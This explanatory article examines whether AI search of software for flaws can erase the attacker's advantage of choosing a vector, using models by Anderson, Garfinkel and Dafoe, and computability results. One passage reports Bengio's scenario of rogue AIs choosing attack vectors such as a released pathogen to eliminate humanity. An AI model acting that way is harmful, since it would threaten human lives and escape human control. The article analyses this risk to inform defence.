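# Whether AI search of the attack surface removes the attacker's choice of vector

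## What is the attacker's choice-of-vector advantage?

In computer security, the attacker's choice-of-vector advantage is that an attacker needs to find only one way into a system, while a defender has to find and close every way in because it cannot know which one the attacker will pick. Bill Young states the rule in roughly this form in *Why Security is Hard*, a computer science lecture at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson (2001) compared defenders to lawmen in the Wild West, who had to guard all of a huge, thinly settled territory because outlaws could strike anywhere in it.

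Practitioners long took this advantage for granted, but AI systems that search software for flaws have now put it in dispute. *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026 by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, presents the optimistic case that defects are finite and that defenders can at last hope to find them all. If that holds generally, the attacker's choice among ways in is worth little, because all of them are shut. The opposing view is that the ways in are effectively unlimited, and that a search closes only those the defender thought to look for.

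### The basic terms

A small wholesaler might sell kitchen equipment through a website that runs on one server in its back office. The firm's attack surface is all the points and means by which someone could attack it: the login page, the order form, the web-server program and the code libraries under it, the office router, the backup disk, and the clerk who answers the phone. An attack vector is one way of attacking, such as sending a malicious request to the order page or phoning the clerk while posing as the web designer. Young teaches a "principle of easiest penetration", that an intruder will use any available means, and his list of targets includes hardware, storage media and people as well as software.

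Suppose the programmer who wrote the order page forgot to check that the order number in a request belongs to the customer who is logged in. Anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's order. The missing check is a vulnerability, a condition that lets someone violate the system's security policy. The policy can be unwritten, as it is here, where the wholesaler just assumed that customers may see only their own orders. A script that runs through all the order numbers and saves the addresses is an exploit, a working method that uses a vulnerability to do harm. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the attacker knows about it and the firm does not. The patch is the change to the program that adds the check.

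The firm could look for the flaw by fuzzing, a standard technique that runs a program on masses of generated inputs to see which make it misbehave. Fuzzing is good at provoking crashes, but it could easily miss this flaw because the server returns a well-formed page to the wrong person without crashing. A human expert or an AI model that reads the source code has a better chance of finding it, if someone asks for the code to be read. Whether anyone asks depends on the firm's threat model, its explicit or tacit account of what someone could attack, who might do it and how. A small wholesaler's threat model is probably tacit and may cover only hackers and perhaps burglars.

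### What the attacker gets to choose

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the literature that the attacker has the advantage and nine that the defender does. Four of the attacker's nine are about choice: attackers need only one success, and they choose whom to strike, when to strike and what to achieve. A ransomware gang can attack whichever firm has the worst defences. It can wait until a newly disclosed flaw leaves many servers weaker than usual. Once inside, it can look around before deciding whether to steal data, corrupt it or lock it up, while the firm has to protect against all three at once.

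The defender's column contains a direct answer to the slogan about one success, which is that attackers usually have to get past several defences in a row. They have to get through the firewall, past the antivirus software, then out again with the data without setting off an alarm, and a misstep at any stage can end the attack. The attacker therefore needs a complete route, and a single bug is often only part of one. Sometimes, though, one bug is enough. Lohn's counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other users' private information on web servers. The affected sites gave every user direct access to a machine that also held everyone else's data, so attackers faced few other barriers. The wholesaler's missing check is the same kind of flaw.

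Defenders also choose what is exposed to attack. The wholesaler can remove a feature, take card details off the server or put the office computers on a separate network, and the attacker has to work with whatever is left. Rebecca Slayton, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), adds that a defender has complete access to its own system and an attacker does not. She concludes that the balance can be judged only for specific operations, goals and adversaries. Lohn likewise does not say which side has the greater advantage overall. This is a good reason to distrust general claims that attack or defence "wins" and to ask instead what a particular attacker could find.

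### When one success is too many

A defence that usually works is good enough for the wholesaler, which has backups and perhaps insurance and can survive a bad week. The attacker's choice of vector matters much more if a single success could do catastrophic harm, and it entered the debate about a world with many powerful AI systems because of this risk.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that the contest would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter, well-behaved systems taking down the bad ones as police and armies do. Yoshua Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, replied to the general form of this argument, in which good AIs prevail because good people outnumber bad ones. He wrote that numbers do not settle the outcome, because rogue AIs "could choose their attack vector" to favour the attacker.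 His main example was a biological weapon, which an attacker can prepare secretly and release at once, leaving the defenders to look for a cure while people die. Human armies have mostly avoided such weapons for fear that the disease would spread to their own side, a fear that an AI seeking to eliminate humanity would not have.

A rogue, here, is a single hostile actor, human or AI, with fewer resources than the defenders together. Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, had earlier set out how the danger from rogues depends on defence. He asked readers to put probabilities on four statements:

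- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defensive measures will protect us.

The approximate risk is then

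$$P_A \times \bigl(1 - (1 - P_B)(1 - P_C)\bigr) \times (1 - P_D).$$

AI search of the attack surface is a proposal for raising $P_D$. It has to raise $P_D$ a long way, because $P_D$ covers every attempt by every rogue. If a defence stops each attempt with probability 0.99, and the attempts are independent, it stops a hundred in a row with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. Independence is a crude assumption, since a defender who survives an attack learns from it, but the chance of stopping every attempt still falls as attempts increase. Lohn makes the same point about AI that speeds up attacks, arguing that if more attacks arrive in the same time, each has to become less likely to succeed just to keep the number of break-ins constant. Bengio expects safe AI systems to help with defence but would not rely on them alone.

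Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most general version of the worry. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has limited means of solving global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough to include an "apocalyptic residual" who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed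 a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could in a year produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom uses "vulnerability" to mean a condition of a whole civilisation, which is far larger than a missing check on an order page. But he says such a vulnerability can close again once some technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop the harm. Whether AI search could be that technology depends on what people expect it to do, and those who argue about it often expect different things.

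### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The strong claim is that defenders can list every attack vector. Mozilla's statement is similar but narrower, because it is only about software defects. A complete list of the bugs in the wholesaler's server would omit another attack vector, the clerk on the phone.

The middle claim is that defenders can find whatever a given rogue would find, and find it first. It allows any number of undiscovered vulnerabilities to remain, so long as the rogue doesn't discover them either. In Lohn's thought experiment, a superior defensive AI identifies and deals with a million attack techniques and vulnerabilities, while an inferior offensive AI identifies only a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker needs just one of its thousand to lie outside the defender's million. If the defender instead finds everything the attacker finds and more,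 the attacker has nothing left to use. A large advantage in computing power therefore does not by itself establish the middle claim, because the outcome also depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap.

LeCun's picture of good AI against bad AI depends on something like the middle claim. Bengio worries mainly about a case in which that claim would fail, where someone finds an improved algorithm that makes one system far more capable than all the others. A rogue with that system could search better than the defenders even with less hardware than they have combined.

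The weak claim is that defenders can make the search too expensive for a rogue. According to Mozilla, this was the industry's working aim before AI search. Browser makers tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could buy them, and so valuable that even those attackers would hesitate to risk exposing one by using it. They did not expect to eliminate exploits entirely. This is a sensible policy against thieves, who are deterred once a break-in costs more than it would earn. It does less against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who are willing to pay a great deal and are excluded only if the price exceeds their means. Since attackers choose their targets, the relevant price is that of attacking the cheapest target where a catastrophe is possible.

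The three claims cannot be ranked simply by strength, because timing also matters. Even if the strong claim is true, attackers could still find a vector before defenders do, since a complete list that defenders finish in 2030 does not help against an attack in 2028. A proof that no complete list is possible would refute the strong claim but not the other two.

### Four conditions for closing a vector

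When defenders close a vector by searching for it, four things have to be true:

1. The defender's model of the system can represent the vector.
2. The search reaches it.
3. The search reaches it before the attacker does.
4. The fix is in place in time.

Defenders can also close vectors without search. Anderson noted that if half of a system's security bugs were stack overflows (a program writing past the end of a reserved piece of memory), a new compiler might remove them all at once, without anyone having to find each one. Where defenders rely on search, though, a vector is closed only if all four conditions hold for it. If each condition in turn ruled out 5 per cent of the remaining vectors, only about 81 per cent would meet all four.

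The first condition is the hardest to check from inside. Young quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier's line that "A good attack is one that the engineers never thought of", and Melissa Danforth's remark that alarms on the doors and upstairs windows don't help a householder who has overlooked the basement windows. An AI that reads every line of the wholesaler's code a thousand times will not find the phone call to the clerk, because the call isn't in the code. More computing power helps only if some of it goes into widening the model. Lohn thinks superhuman systems might do this, and identify risks in complex systems that people would never consider.

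Within the model, a search can still miss things. Mozilla found that fuzzing worked well but unevenly, because some parts of a browser are harder to fuzz than others. On the wholesaler's site, a flaw might appear only when a customer combines a discount code with a partial refund, and a tester could try for years without producing that combination. Cheap AI search is most promising for finding flaws that are missed this way.

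A defender able to find every vulnerability in its system may still not find each one before an attacker does. Slayton describes a race in which both sides hunt for randomly scattered vulnerabilities, one to exploit them and the other to patch them. When the number of vulnerabilities is vast, she writes, the defence is unlikely to find and patch every one before the offence finds and exploits it. A defender that has found nearly all the flaws can still lose if the attacker finds one of the others first.

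Then somebody has to install the fix. Defenders need their systems to keep running, and a bad update can do as much harm as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many sectors. Caution about patches is therefore reasonable, but it takes time. Large companies have staff who test updates and watch their networks around the clock, while the wholesaler's owner restarts the server when the shop is quiet. Until then, an attacker can still use a flaw that somebody else found and repaired weeks ago.

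## How much of the attack surface must a defender search to find the attacker's bug first?

Even if every patch took effect as soon as it was written, a defender would still have to find each flaw before an attacker did. How much searching that takes depends on how many flaws there are, how hard they are to find and how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. Ross Anderson's 2001 model and a 2019 model use nearly the same arithmetic, but the task looks hopeless in Anderson's, while the defender eventually wins in the later one.

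### Paddy and Brian

In Anderson's example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get the list of informers in Belfast. Brian's job is to stop him. The computer runs a large product such as Windows 2000. Anderson supposes that the product has 1,000,000 bugs, each with a mean time between failures of 1,000,000,000 hours, which is how long random testing would take, on average, to find any particular bug. Paddy has a day job and can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, and can do 10,000,000 hours a year.

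If a bug takes $M$ hours to find on average, the chance that a random search finds it within $t$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-t/M}.$$

For Paddy, $t/M$ is one in a million, so he can expect to find about one of the million bugs in a year. For Brian, $t/M$ is 0.01, so he finds just under 1 per cent of the bugs, or about 10,000. Which bugs Brian finds is independent of which one Paddy finds, so although Brian does ten thousand times as much work, his chance of finding Paddy's bug is only about 1 per cent.

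The figures in Anderson's paper are different. In it, Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10 per cent chance, which would take 100 million hours of testing, ten times what he has in the paper. The figures are consistent in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter in the first edition of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001), where Brian's ten million hours yield 10,000 bugs and a 1 per cent chance. Anderson then has him declare martial law and set all of Britain's 50,000 computer science graduates to reading Windows code, which brings him to 100 million hours a year. Anderson probably combined these two steps in the paper. In *Economics*, a chapter in the third edition (2020), he recalls that he distilled the paper from the final edit of the book.

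Anderson concluded that "Paddy has thermodynamics on his side" even when Brian has the conscripts. After ten years they have put in a billion hours, and the chance that they have found Paddy's first bug is 63 per cent. By then Paddy has about ten bugs, and the chance that Brian has found all ten is around 1 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of finding even one particular bug, Brian needs 4.6 billion hours, or 46 years of work by the whole conscript army.

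Most bugs are harmless to security, and Anderson considered whether this changes the result. If only 1 per cent are security-critical, the pool shrinks to 10,000. That figure is reasonable, since Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, gave a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of typical industrial code, or about 11,700 in the 35 million lines that Anderson gives for Windows 2000. Paddy now needs a hundred volunteers, or a grey market for swapping information, to get his one bug a year. But Brian's chance of having found that bug is still 1 per cent, because his coverage doesn't depend on the number of bugs.

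### What happens when both sides search harder

Eric Rescorla (2005) argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* that if an attacker is unlikely to rediscover the bug a defender has just found, removing that bug does little to stop the attacker, and much of the money spent on finding and patching bugs is wasted. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, accept that this can be right when defenders search a little, but argue that it no longer holds when defenders search a lot.

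In their model a system has $N$ vulnerabilities. The attacker spends effort $A$ and the defender effort $D$, measured so that one unit of effort buys one expected discovery. The attacker therefore finds $\min(N, A)$ vulnerabilities, since nobody can find more than there are. The defender finds $\min(N, D)$ and misses a fraction $(N - \min(N, D))/N$. If the two searches are independent, the defender misses that same fraction of the attacker's discoveries, and the expected number of zero-days in the attacker's hands is

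$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \cdot \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}.$$

If a system has ten vulnerabilities and each side spends enough effort to find $x$ of them, the attacker can expect to hold $x(10 - x)/10$ zero-days. That number is 0.9 when each side finds one vulnerability, peaks at 2.5 when each finds five, falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine, and reaches zero when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive, because growth in effort on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. At low effort, the two sides mostly find different vulnerabilities, so the attacker can use those the defender missed. At high effort, the defender misses few. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is worth much more than twice as much when it covers the whole border as when it covers half, because an army can walk around the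 half-built wall.

A defender does better by outspending the attacker. If the defender spends ten times as much, the expected number of zero-days becomes $x(1 - x)$, where $x$ is the attacker's effort, which never exceeds 0.25. In a system with ten vulnerabilities, a tenfold advantage is nearly enough to leave the attacker with no zero-day.

If the system has a million vulnerabilities, and the attacker finds 1,000 and the defender 10,000, the defender's advantage is still tenfold. But the attacker can expect 990 zero-days, because the defender has covered only 1 per cent of the pool. Extra computing power helps the defender only as far as it raises that coverage. In Lohn's contest, the defender makes a million discoveries and the attacker a thousand. The attacker has about 900 that the defender missed if there are ten million vulnerabilities to find, and none if there are exactly a million.

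The coverage a defender needs also depends on how much failure it can tolerate. If an attacker has found 1,000 vulnerabilities in a pool of a million, the defender must find 999,000 to reduce the expected number of zero-days to one. Where a single success would be catastrophic, an expected value of one is far too high, and reducing it to 0.01 means missing no more than ten vulnerabilities in the million.

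High coverage also raises the attacker's costs, which could help price rogues out. To have one expected zero-day, an attacker must make $1/(1 - c)$ discoveries, where $c$ is the defender's coverage. At 1 per cent coverage the attacker's costs barely rise, and at 50 per cent they double. They rise a hundredfold at 99 per cent and a thousandfold at 99.9 per cent, so almost all of the deterrent effect comes from the last few per cent of the search.

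Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better discovery tools, including those built with AI, as an increase in both sides' effort. If we apply this to Paddy and Brian, the results change surprisingly unevenly as the tools improve. In the table below, a new tool multiplies the value of every hour of testing by the same factor for both men, so Brian always stays ten thousand times ahead.

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Brian's coverage | Paddy's expected zero-days |
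|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 500 | 500 | 99.3% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

A hundredfold improvement in search leaves Brian far worse off than no improvement would, but a thousandfold improvement leaves Paddy with almost no chance of a successful attack. Anderson and Rescorla were describing the top of this table, while the hope that AI search will exhaust the supply of bugs corresponds to the bottom. A defender in the middle rows could easily mistake a temporary setback for a permanent one.

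The bottom rows apply only if the defender can saturate the attack surface. Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defence as a case where the defender probably cannot. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of destroying its target and a ship fires two at every incoming missile. A quarter of the missiles get through, so four missiles produce one hit on average and four hundred produce a hundred. Doubling both arsenals doubles the damage at any scale, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they were dense enough to block every missile. If the ways into a system are effectively unlimited, security resembles missile defence. The model cannot settle whether they are, because it assumes a finite $N$. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work.

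### How much the assumptions matter

Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, no new vulnerabilities appear during the search, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort. They examine each assumption in an appendix and report that reasonable adjustments, such as allowing for correlated discoveries or diminishing returns, do not upset the basic mechanism. This supports the shape of the curve, but it is weaker evidence about how long a defender might have to wait for the curve to turn, which the assumptions affect most.

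Correlation between the two sides' discoveries can greatly reduce the expected number of zero-days. Suppose both sides' tools can reach only the same 10,000 of the million vulnerabilities. A defender who finds 10,000 has then found all 1,000 of the attacker's, and the expected number of zero-days drops from 990 to zero. The defender has still found only 1 per cent of the program's vulnerabilities, but they include everything this attacker could find, which is all the middle claim requires. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that more correlation favours the defender, and suggest that highly optimised tools might find more similar sets of bugs than people do with their own varied methods.

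The bugs that attackers and defenders find need not be strongly correlated, however. Anderson observed in *System Evaluation and Assurance* that testers with different aims find different bugs, so a foreign intelligence agency might spend 100 hours on a program that had withstood 10,000 hours of public scrutiny and still find a new way in. In the third edition he asked whether real bugs are independent and discovered at random, as in his early models, or whether correlation and the vendor's inside knowledge skew the contest. Only measured rates of rediscovery can answer that. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the best evidence available in 2019 inconclusive, though it leaned towards Rescorla's view that two parties rarely find the same bug.

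Each unit of effort also finds less than one new vulnerability on average, because a random search keeps running into bugs it has already found. This is why Brian's coverage in the table climbs towards 100 per cent without reaching it. In the system with ten vulnerabilities, the attacker's expected number of zero-days still peaks at 2.5 under random search, but it declines later. When each side has spent ten units of effort, enough to find everything under the linear assumption, each has found only 63 per cent of the vulnerabilities, and the attacker can still expect 2.3 zero-days.

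Real software is harder still to search, because some of its bugs are harder to find than others. *System Evaluation and Assurance* reports that after $t$ hours of testing and repair, a large system fails at a rate of about $k/t$, where $k$ is a constant that depends on factors such as the initial quality of the code. Researchers first noticed this pattern in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, and many other studies have since confirmed it. Testing tends to remove the easy bugs first, so each halving of the failure rate takes as much testing as everything that came before it. Safety engineers have a similar rule that achieving a million hours between failures takes at least a million hours of testing.

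This law has a consequence for the race. Suppose Brian tests for $t$ hours and fixes what he finds, and Paddy then tests in the same way for $a$ hours. Paddy carries on where Brian left off, so his expected haul is

$$\int_t^{t+a} \frac{k}{s}\,ds = k \ln\left(1 + \frac{a}{t}\right).$$

Only the ratio of their hours matters. If $k$ is 1,000 and Brian has ten times Paddy's hours, Paddy finds about 95 bugs. If Brian has ten thousand times Paddy's hours, Paddy finds 0.1. A tool that makes both men a thousand times faster changes neither figure. While the law holds, a shared improvement in AI search favours neither side, and the defender gains only by outspending the attacker or keeping the better tools to itself. A well-funded defender does better here than in Anderson's example with identical bugs, because both sides tend to find the easy bugs first, and Brian gets to them before Paddy does.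 If the number of bugs is finite, the law must eventually break down and saturation set in, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expect. But the law doesn't indicate when, and the period before then, in which shared improvements favour neither side, could be very long.

New code keeps adding vulnerabilities. Suppose updates add 1,000 a year and the defender's annual search removes 90 per cent of those present. If both continue, the total settles at about 1,100 before each search and 110 after it. Anderson noted that a product's quality can, but need not, reach this kind of equilibrium, and that once programmers reuse well-tested libraries, most of the remaining failures come from the new code around them. An attacker who knows this will search the latest release first. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated discovery would decisively favour defence if defenders could find large majorities of their vulnerabilities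 and do so faster than programmers introduce new ones.

A fourth, implicit assumption is that the defender makes a vulnerability harmless as soon as they find it. The model doesn't count a vulnerability as a zero-day if both sides have found it, even if the attacker found it first and has been using it for a month. In practice, $D$ in the formula should be the number of vulnerabilities fixed. If a defender finds 999,000 out of a million but has installed fixes for only 900,000, an attacker with 1,000 discoveries has about 100 that still work, compared with one under the formula. Anderson anticipated this problem for Brian, who would report so many bugs that Microsoft would stop reading his reports. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their general model has a single round and cannot represent changes over time. They conjecture that more rounds would not usually alter the pattern, but say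 they have not explored this in depth.

### Two ways out of the trap

Anderson allowed that a defender might escape his statistics by changing the system, and he named two changes that could do it.

A defender can remove many bugs with a single fix, such as a compiler that prevents stack overflows. The gain in coverage depends on the share of bugs in that class. If half of Brian's million bugs are overflows, the new compiler cuts Paddy's expected zero-days from 0.99 a year to about 0.5, which slows him but does not stop him. If all of them are overflows, *System Evaluation and Assurance* treats them as a single vulnerability for modelling purposes, and the defender's disadvantage disappears.

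The other is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search thoroughly. Unlike merely supposing that few bugs are critical, this tells the defender where to search. Suppose engineers rebuild Windows so that a breach has to go through a core one-thousandth the size of the whole, containing 1,000 of the million bugs. With all the testing concentrated there, each bug might take a million hours to find instead of a billion. Paddy concentrates on the core too, and still finds about one bug a year. But with ten million hours of testing, Brian now finds about 99.995 per cent of the core's bugs, almost certainly including Paddy's. Engineers had understood the principle since the early 1970s. Anderson doubted that they would get to apply it to a mass-market product soon, because a minimal core makes applications harder to write, and a company selling an operating system has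 more reason to please application developers than defenders like Brian.

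## Is a complete list of a program's vulnerabilities possible in principle?

A small core is easier to search than the whole of Windows, but Brian still needs a way to tell when he has finished. The models fixed the number of bugs in advance, so he could count the ones he found until he reached the total, but he doesn't have that total for real software. Computability theory, the study of which questions a computer can answer at all, limits what he can find out about real software, and some writers on security have concluded that vulnerabilities never run out.

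### A perfect detector would solve the halting problem

The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single method always gets this right. Suppose a program called HALTS could do it. A programmer could then write a second program that gives its own code to HALTS, then loops for ever if HALTS predicts it will stop and stops if HALTS predicts it will loop. HALTS is wrong about this program either way, so HALTS cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no program can answer every case correctly.

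A short construction carries this over to security. Suppose the security policy forbids writing to one memory address, perhaps the one that holds the administrator's password. Take any computation P and build a program T that does two things:

1. It runs P inside a simulator that has no access to the forbidden address.
2. If P finishes, it writes a zero to the forbidden address.

T violates the policy if P halts, and otherwise never does. Now imagine a perfect vulnerability detector, which reads any program and always answers correctly whether that program can violate the policy. Its answer about T would also reveal whether P halts, so anyone who owned the detector could solve the halting problem. Since nobody can, there is no such detector. (The simulator is there because P might otherwise make the forbidden write itself, and then the answer about T would reveal nothing about halting.)

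For example, P could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. The detector would settle his conjecture by checking T for a bad memory write.

Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, a semantic property is undecidable if some programs have it and others don't. Semantic properties concern what a program does when it runs, not how its text reads. It is easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "password", but whether the program ever sends the password to a stranger is a semantic property. So is whether an AI agent stays within its refund limit, an example from *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026). As in the earlier proof, T runs P and then does whatever the property is about. Faster computers don't help, and neither does a cleverer AI, because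 an AI model running on a computer is itself a program.

### Spring's case for an unlimited supply

Security writers had long argued about whether vulnerabilities are sparse, so that each repair noticeably reduces the danger, or dense, so that one more repair hardly matters. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Jonathan Spring (2023) applied computability theory to the question and favored the view that they are dense. He found no reason to doubt that undiscovered vulnerabilities are "essentially unlimited in practice", and recommended that defenders focus on distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand a breach.

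In his proof, Spring imagines a function that labels every state of every machine as secure or insecure, where a state is a snapshot of the whole computation at one moment. Labeling them all would require determining whether the states ever end, which amounts to determining whether the machine halts, so no program can compute the function. He accepts that someone could construct the function for a particular machine and input, but says this amounts to declaring a security policy for that machine.

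His stronger conclusion, that any modern deployed software always has more vulnerabilities to find, doesn't follow, as the program T shows. T has one vulnerability if P halts and none if P doesn't. We may be unable to tell which, but there is never a second one. Undecidability limits what a general method can find out about programs, and a program can be hard to judge even if it has no vulnerabilities.

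Spring also writes that undecidable means uncountable, which is a mistake. A set is countable if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Any input a program receives in a finite time is a finite string of symbols, and finite strings are countable because one can number those of length one, then those of length two, and so on. The inputs that trigger violations are therefore countable. Programs are countable too, since they are also finite strings, yet the question of which programs halt is undecidable.

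The mix-up matters because Spring thinks a countable infinity of vulnerable states might be acceptable, since some program should be able to list them. But some countable sets, such as the set of programs that never halt, cannot be listed by any program. Correcting the mistake leaves the forbidden-write proof intact and removes one of Spring's reasons for thinking that vulnerabilities are too numerous to list.

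In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) try to construct a program with infinitely many vulnerabilities. Their Vulnerability Factory is a 622-line program with 11 ordinary flaws. Each time it runs, it writes and compiles a new module containing five more, so after $k$ runs there are $11 + 5k$, with no upper limit on an idealised computer. They count the flaws in each new module as separate vulnerabilities because CVE, the standard catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, gives separate identifiers to flaws in separate components.

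This proves that one program can have endlessly many vulnerabilities, but it gives the pessimist little support. All the new modules come from one template, and Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos note that analysing the template is enough to confirm the five flaws in every module it will produce. The owner could prevent all future flaws of this kind by deleting the generator. An infinite number of vulnerabilities can therefore have a finite description and a single fix. They also concede that their result does not show that any given program has infinitely many vulnerabilities, and that it may still be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in a well-engineered program.

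### Real computers are finite

Turing's proof applies to an idealised machine with unlimited memory, now called a Turing machine. A real computer has a fixed amount of memory and so a finite number of states. If it runs without outside input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself for ever. Someone could therefore decide, in principle, whether it halts by watching for a repeated state.

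Spring has two replies. The first is that a program has too many possible states to check exhaustively. A program that can use 3.5 GB of a phone's 4 GB of memory has $256^{3{,}500{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, a number with about 8.4 billion digits. Cryptographers regard $2^{256}$ possibilities, a number with only 78 digits, as beyond exhaustive search. Even if a verification tool could reduce each kilobyte of memory to one logical statement, Spring calculates that more than $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations of statements would remain.

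That rules out checking the states one by one, but it has little bearing on proof, which can cover any number of states at once. A routine that adds eight four-byte numbers takes 32 bytes of input, so it has $2^{256}$ possible inputs, yet a student can prove in a few lines that it never writes outside its own memory. Spring himself gives the example of a loop over a one-kilobyte array, where one statement can stand in for $2^{8192}$ memory states. How hard a program is to verify depends on how regular it is, which the number of states doesn't measure.

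His second reply is that a program connected to a network or a keyboard has, in effect, unlimited memory, because it can go on reading and writing indefinitely. That fairly describes what the program and the internet could compute together. But a defender can simply assume that the outside world may send anything, and ask whether some sequence of messages could take this one computer from its starting state to a forbidden one. With finitely many states, that question is decidable, because any route longer than the number of states visits some state twice, so a searcher can cut out the loop and only needs to check shorter routes. The network therefore doesn't make the problem undecidable, though it is still far too large to solve by brute force. With or without a network, defenders have to rely on the structure of the program.

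### What a search can and cannot certify

Finding a vulnerability is a very different task from showing that none remain. Suppose that any violation of a policy shows up after finitely many steps, as a forbidden write does. A defender with unlimited time can then eventually find every violation by running the program on every input. Since some runs may never end, the defender has to interleave them by running one step of the first input, then two steps of each of the first two, then three steps of each of the first three, and so on. If the program is safe, though, this search goes on forever, and the defender never learns from it that the program is safe.

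For some policies, one run is not enough to show a violation. If a program must not reveal a secret, showing a leak takes two runs that differ only in the secret and produce different output. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) extends this to policies that allow a small leak. On one standard measure of leakage, showing that a program exceeds a limit of $q$ bits takes $\lfloor 2^q \rfloor + 1$ runs, so a limit of one bit takes three. If leakage is measured by Shannon entropy instead, no fixed number of runs is always enough. A tool that examines runs one at a time will miss all these kinds of leaks, however long it works.

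Spring argues that defenders can't use fuzzing even to estimate how many vulnerabilities are left in the way that ecologists estimate the fish in a lake. Ecologists tag one catch and count the tagged fish in the next. If each catch is 100 fish and the second contains ten tagged ones, the lake has about 1,000. Spring says this doesn't work for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because two fuzzing campaigns are not independent samples. If a fuzzer has run for 300 hours and found nothing, he says, it is unclear what anyone should believe about the vulnerabilities that remain.

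Proof can sometimes provide the certificate that testing can't. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a defender needs an answer only for the programs in use. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a textbook chapter on software verification, notes that halting is decidable for some programming languages expressive enough to write device drivers. Engineers have proved strong properties of entire systems, including the small operating-system core seL4. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a paper on systems that check AI reasoning, states that the correctness of a given proof is decidable. A defender can therefore have an AI model search for proofs by unreliable guesswork and trust any proof that a simple checking program accepts.

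Whatever proof system a defender uses, some safe programs have no proof of safety in it. If every safe program had one, a defender could search for a violation and a proof of safety at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed. Together they would make a perfect detector, which is impossible. The lack of a proof is a reason to avoid writing those programs, but it need not prevent a defender from certifying others.

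### Rejecting some safe programs

Static analysers examine code without running it. *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) calls an analysis sound if it never accepts an incorrect program (it misses nothing), and complete if it always accepts a correct one (it raises no false alarms). Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an analyser that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete. By Rice's theorem, no analyser that always finishes can be both sound and complete for all programs.

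Useful sound analysers reject some safe programs because they work with approximations. Suppose a program reads a number $x$ between 0 and 10 and looks up position $x - x$, which is always 0, in a table. An analyser that tracks only ranges calculates that $x - x$ lies between −10 and 10, and warns that the program might read memory before the start of the table. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) observes that designers often give up completeness from the start and use such ranges although they obviously cannot prove safety in every case.

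*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* estimates that with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a program of a few hundred thousand lines would need several person-years of manual proof to show that no error is possible. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) explains that most practical bug finders instead keep false alarms low, so that developers take the reports seriously, and miss some errors as a result. A clean report from such a tool therefore does not show that the program is free of errors. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) proved in *Elusive but Coverable* that for any non-trivial approximation, no computer can list all the programs that the approximation handles without losing precision, so defenders cannot expect a complete list of the programs that suit their analyser.

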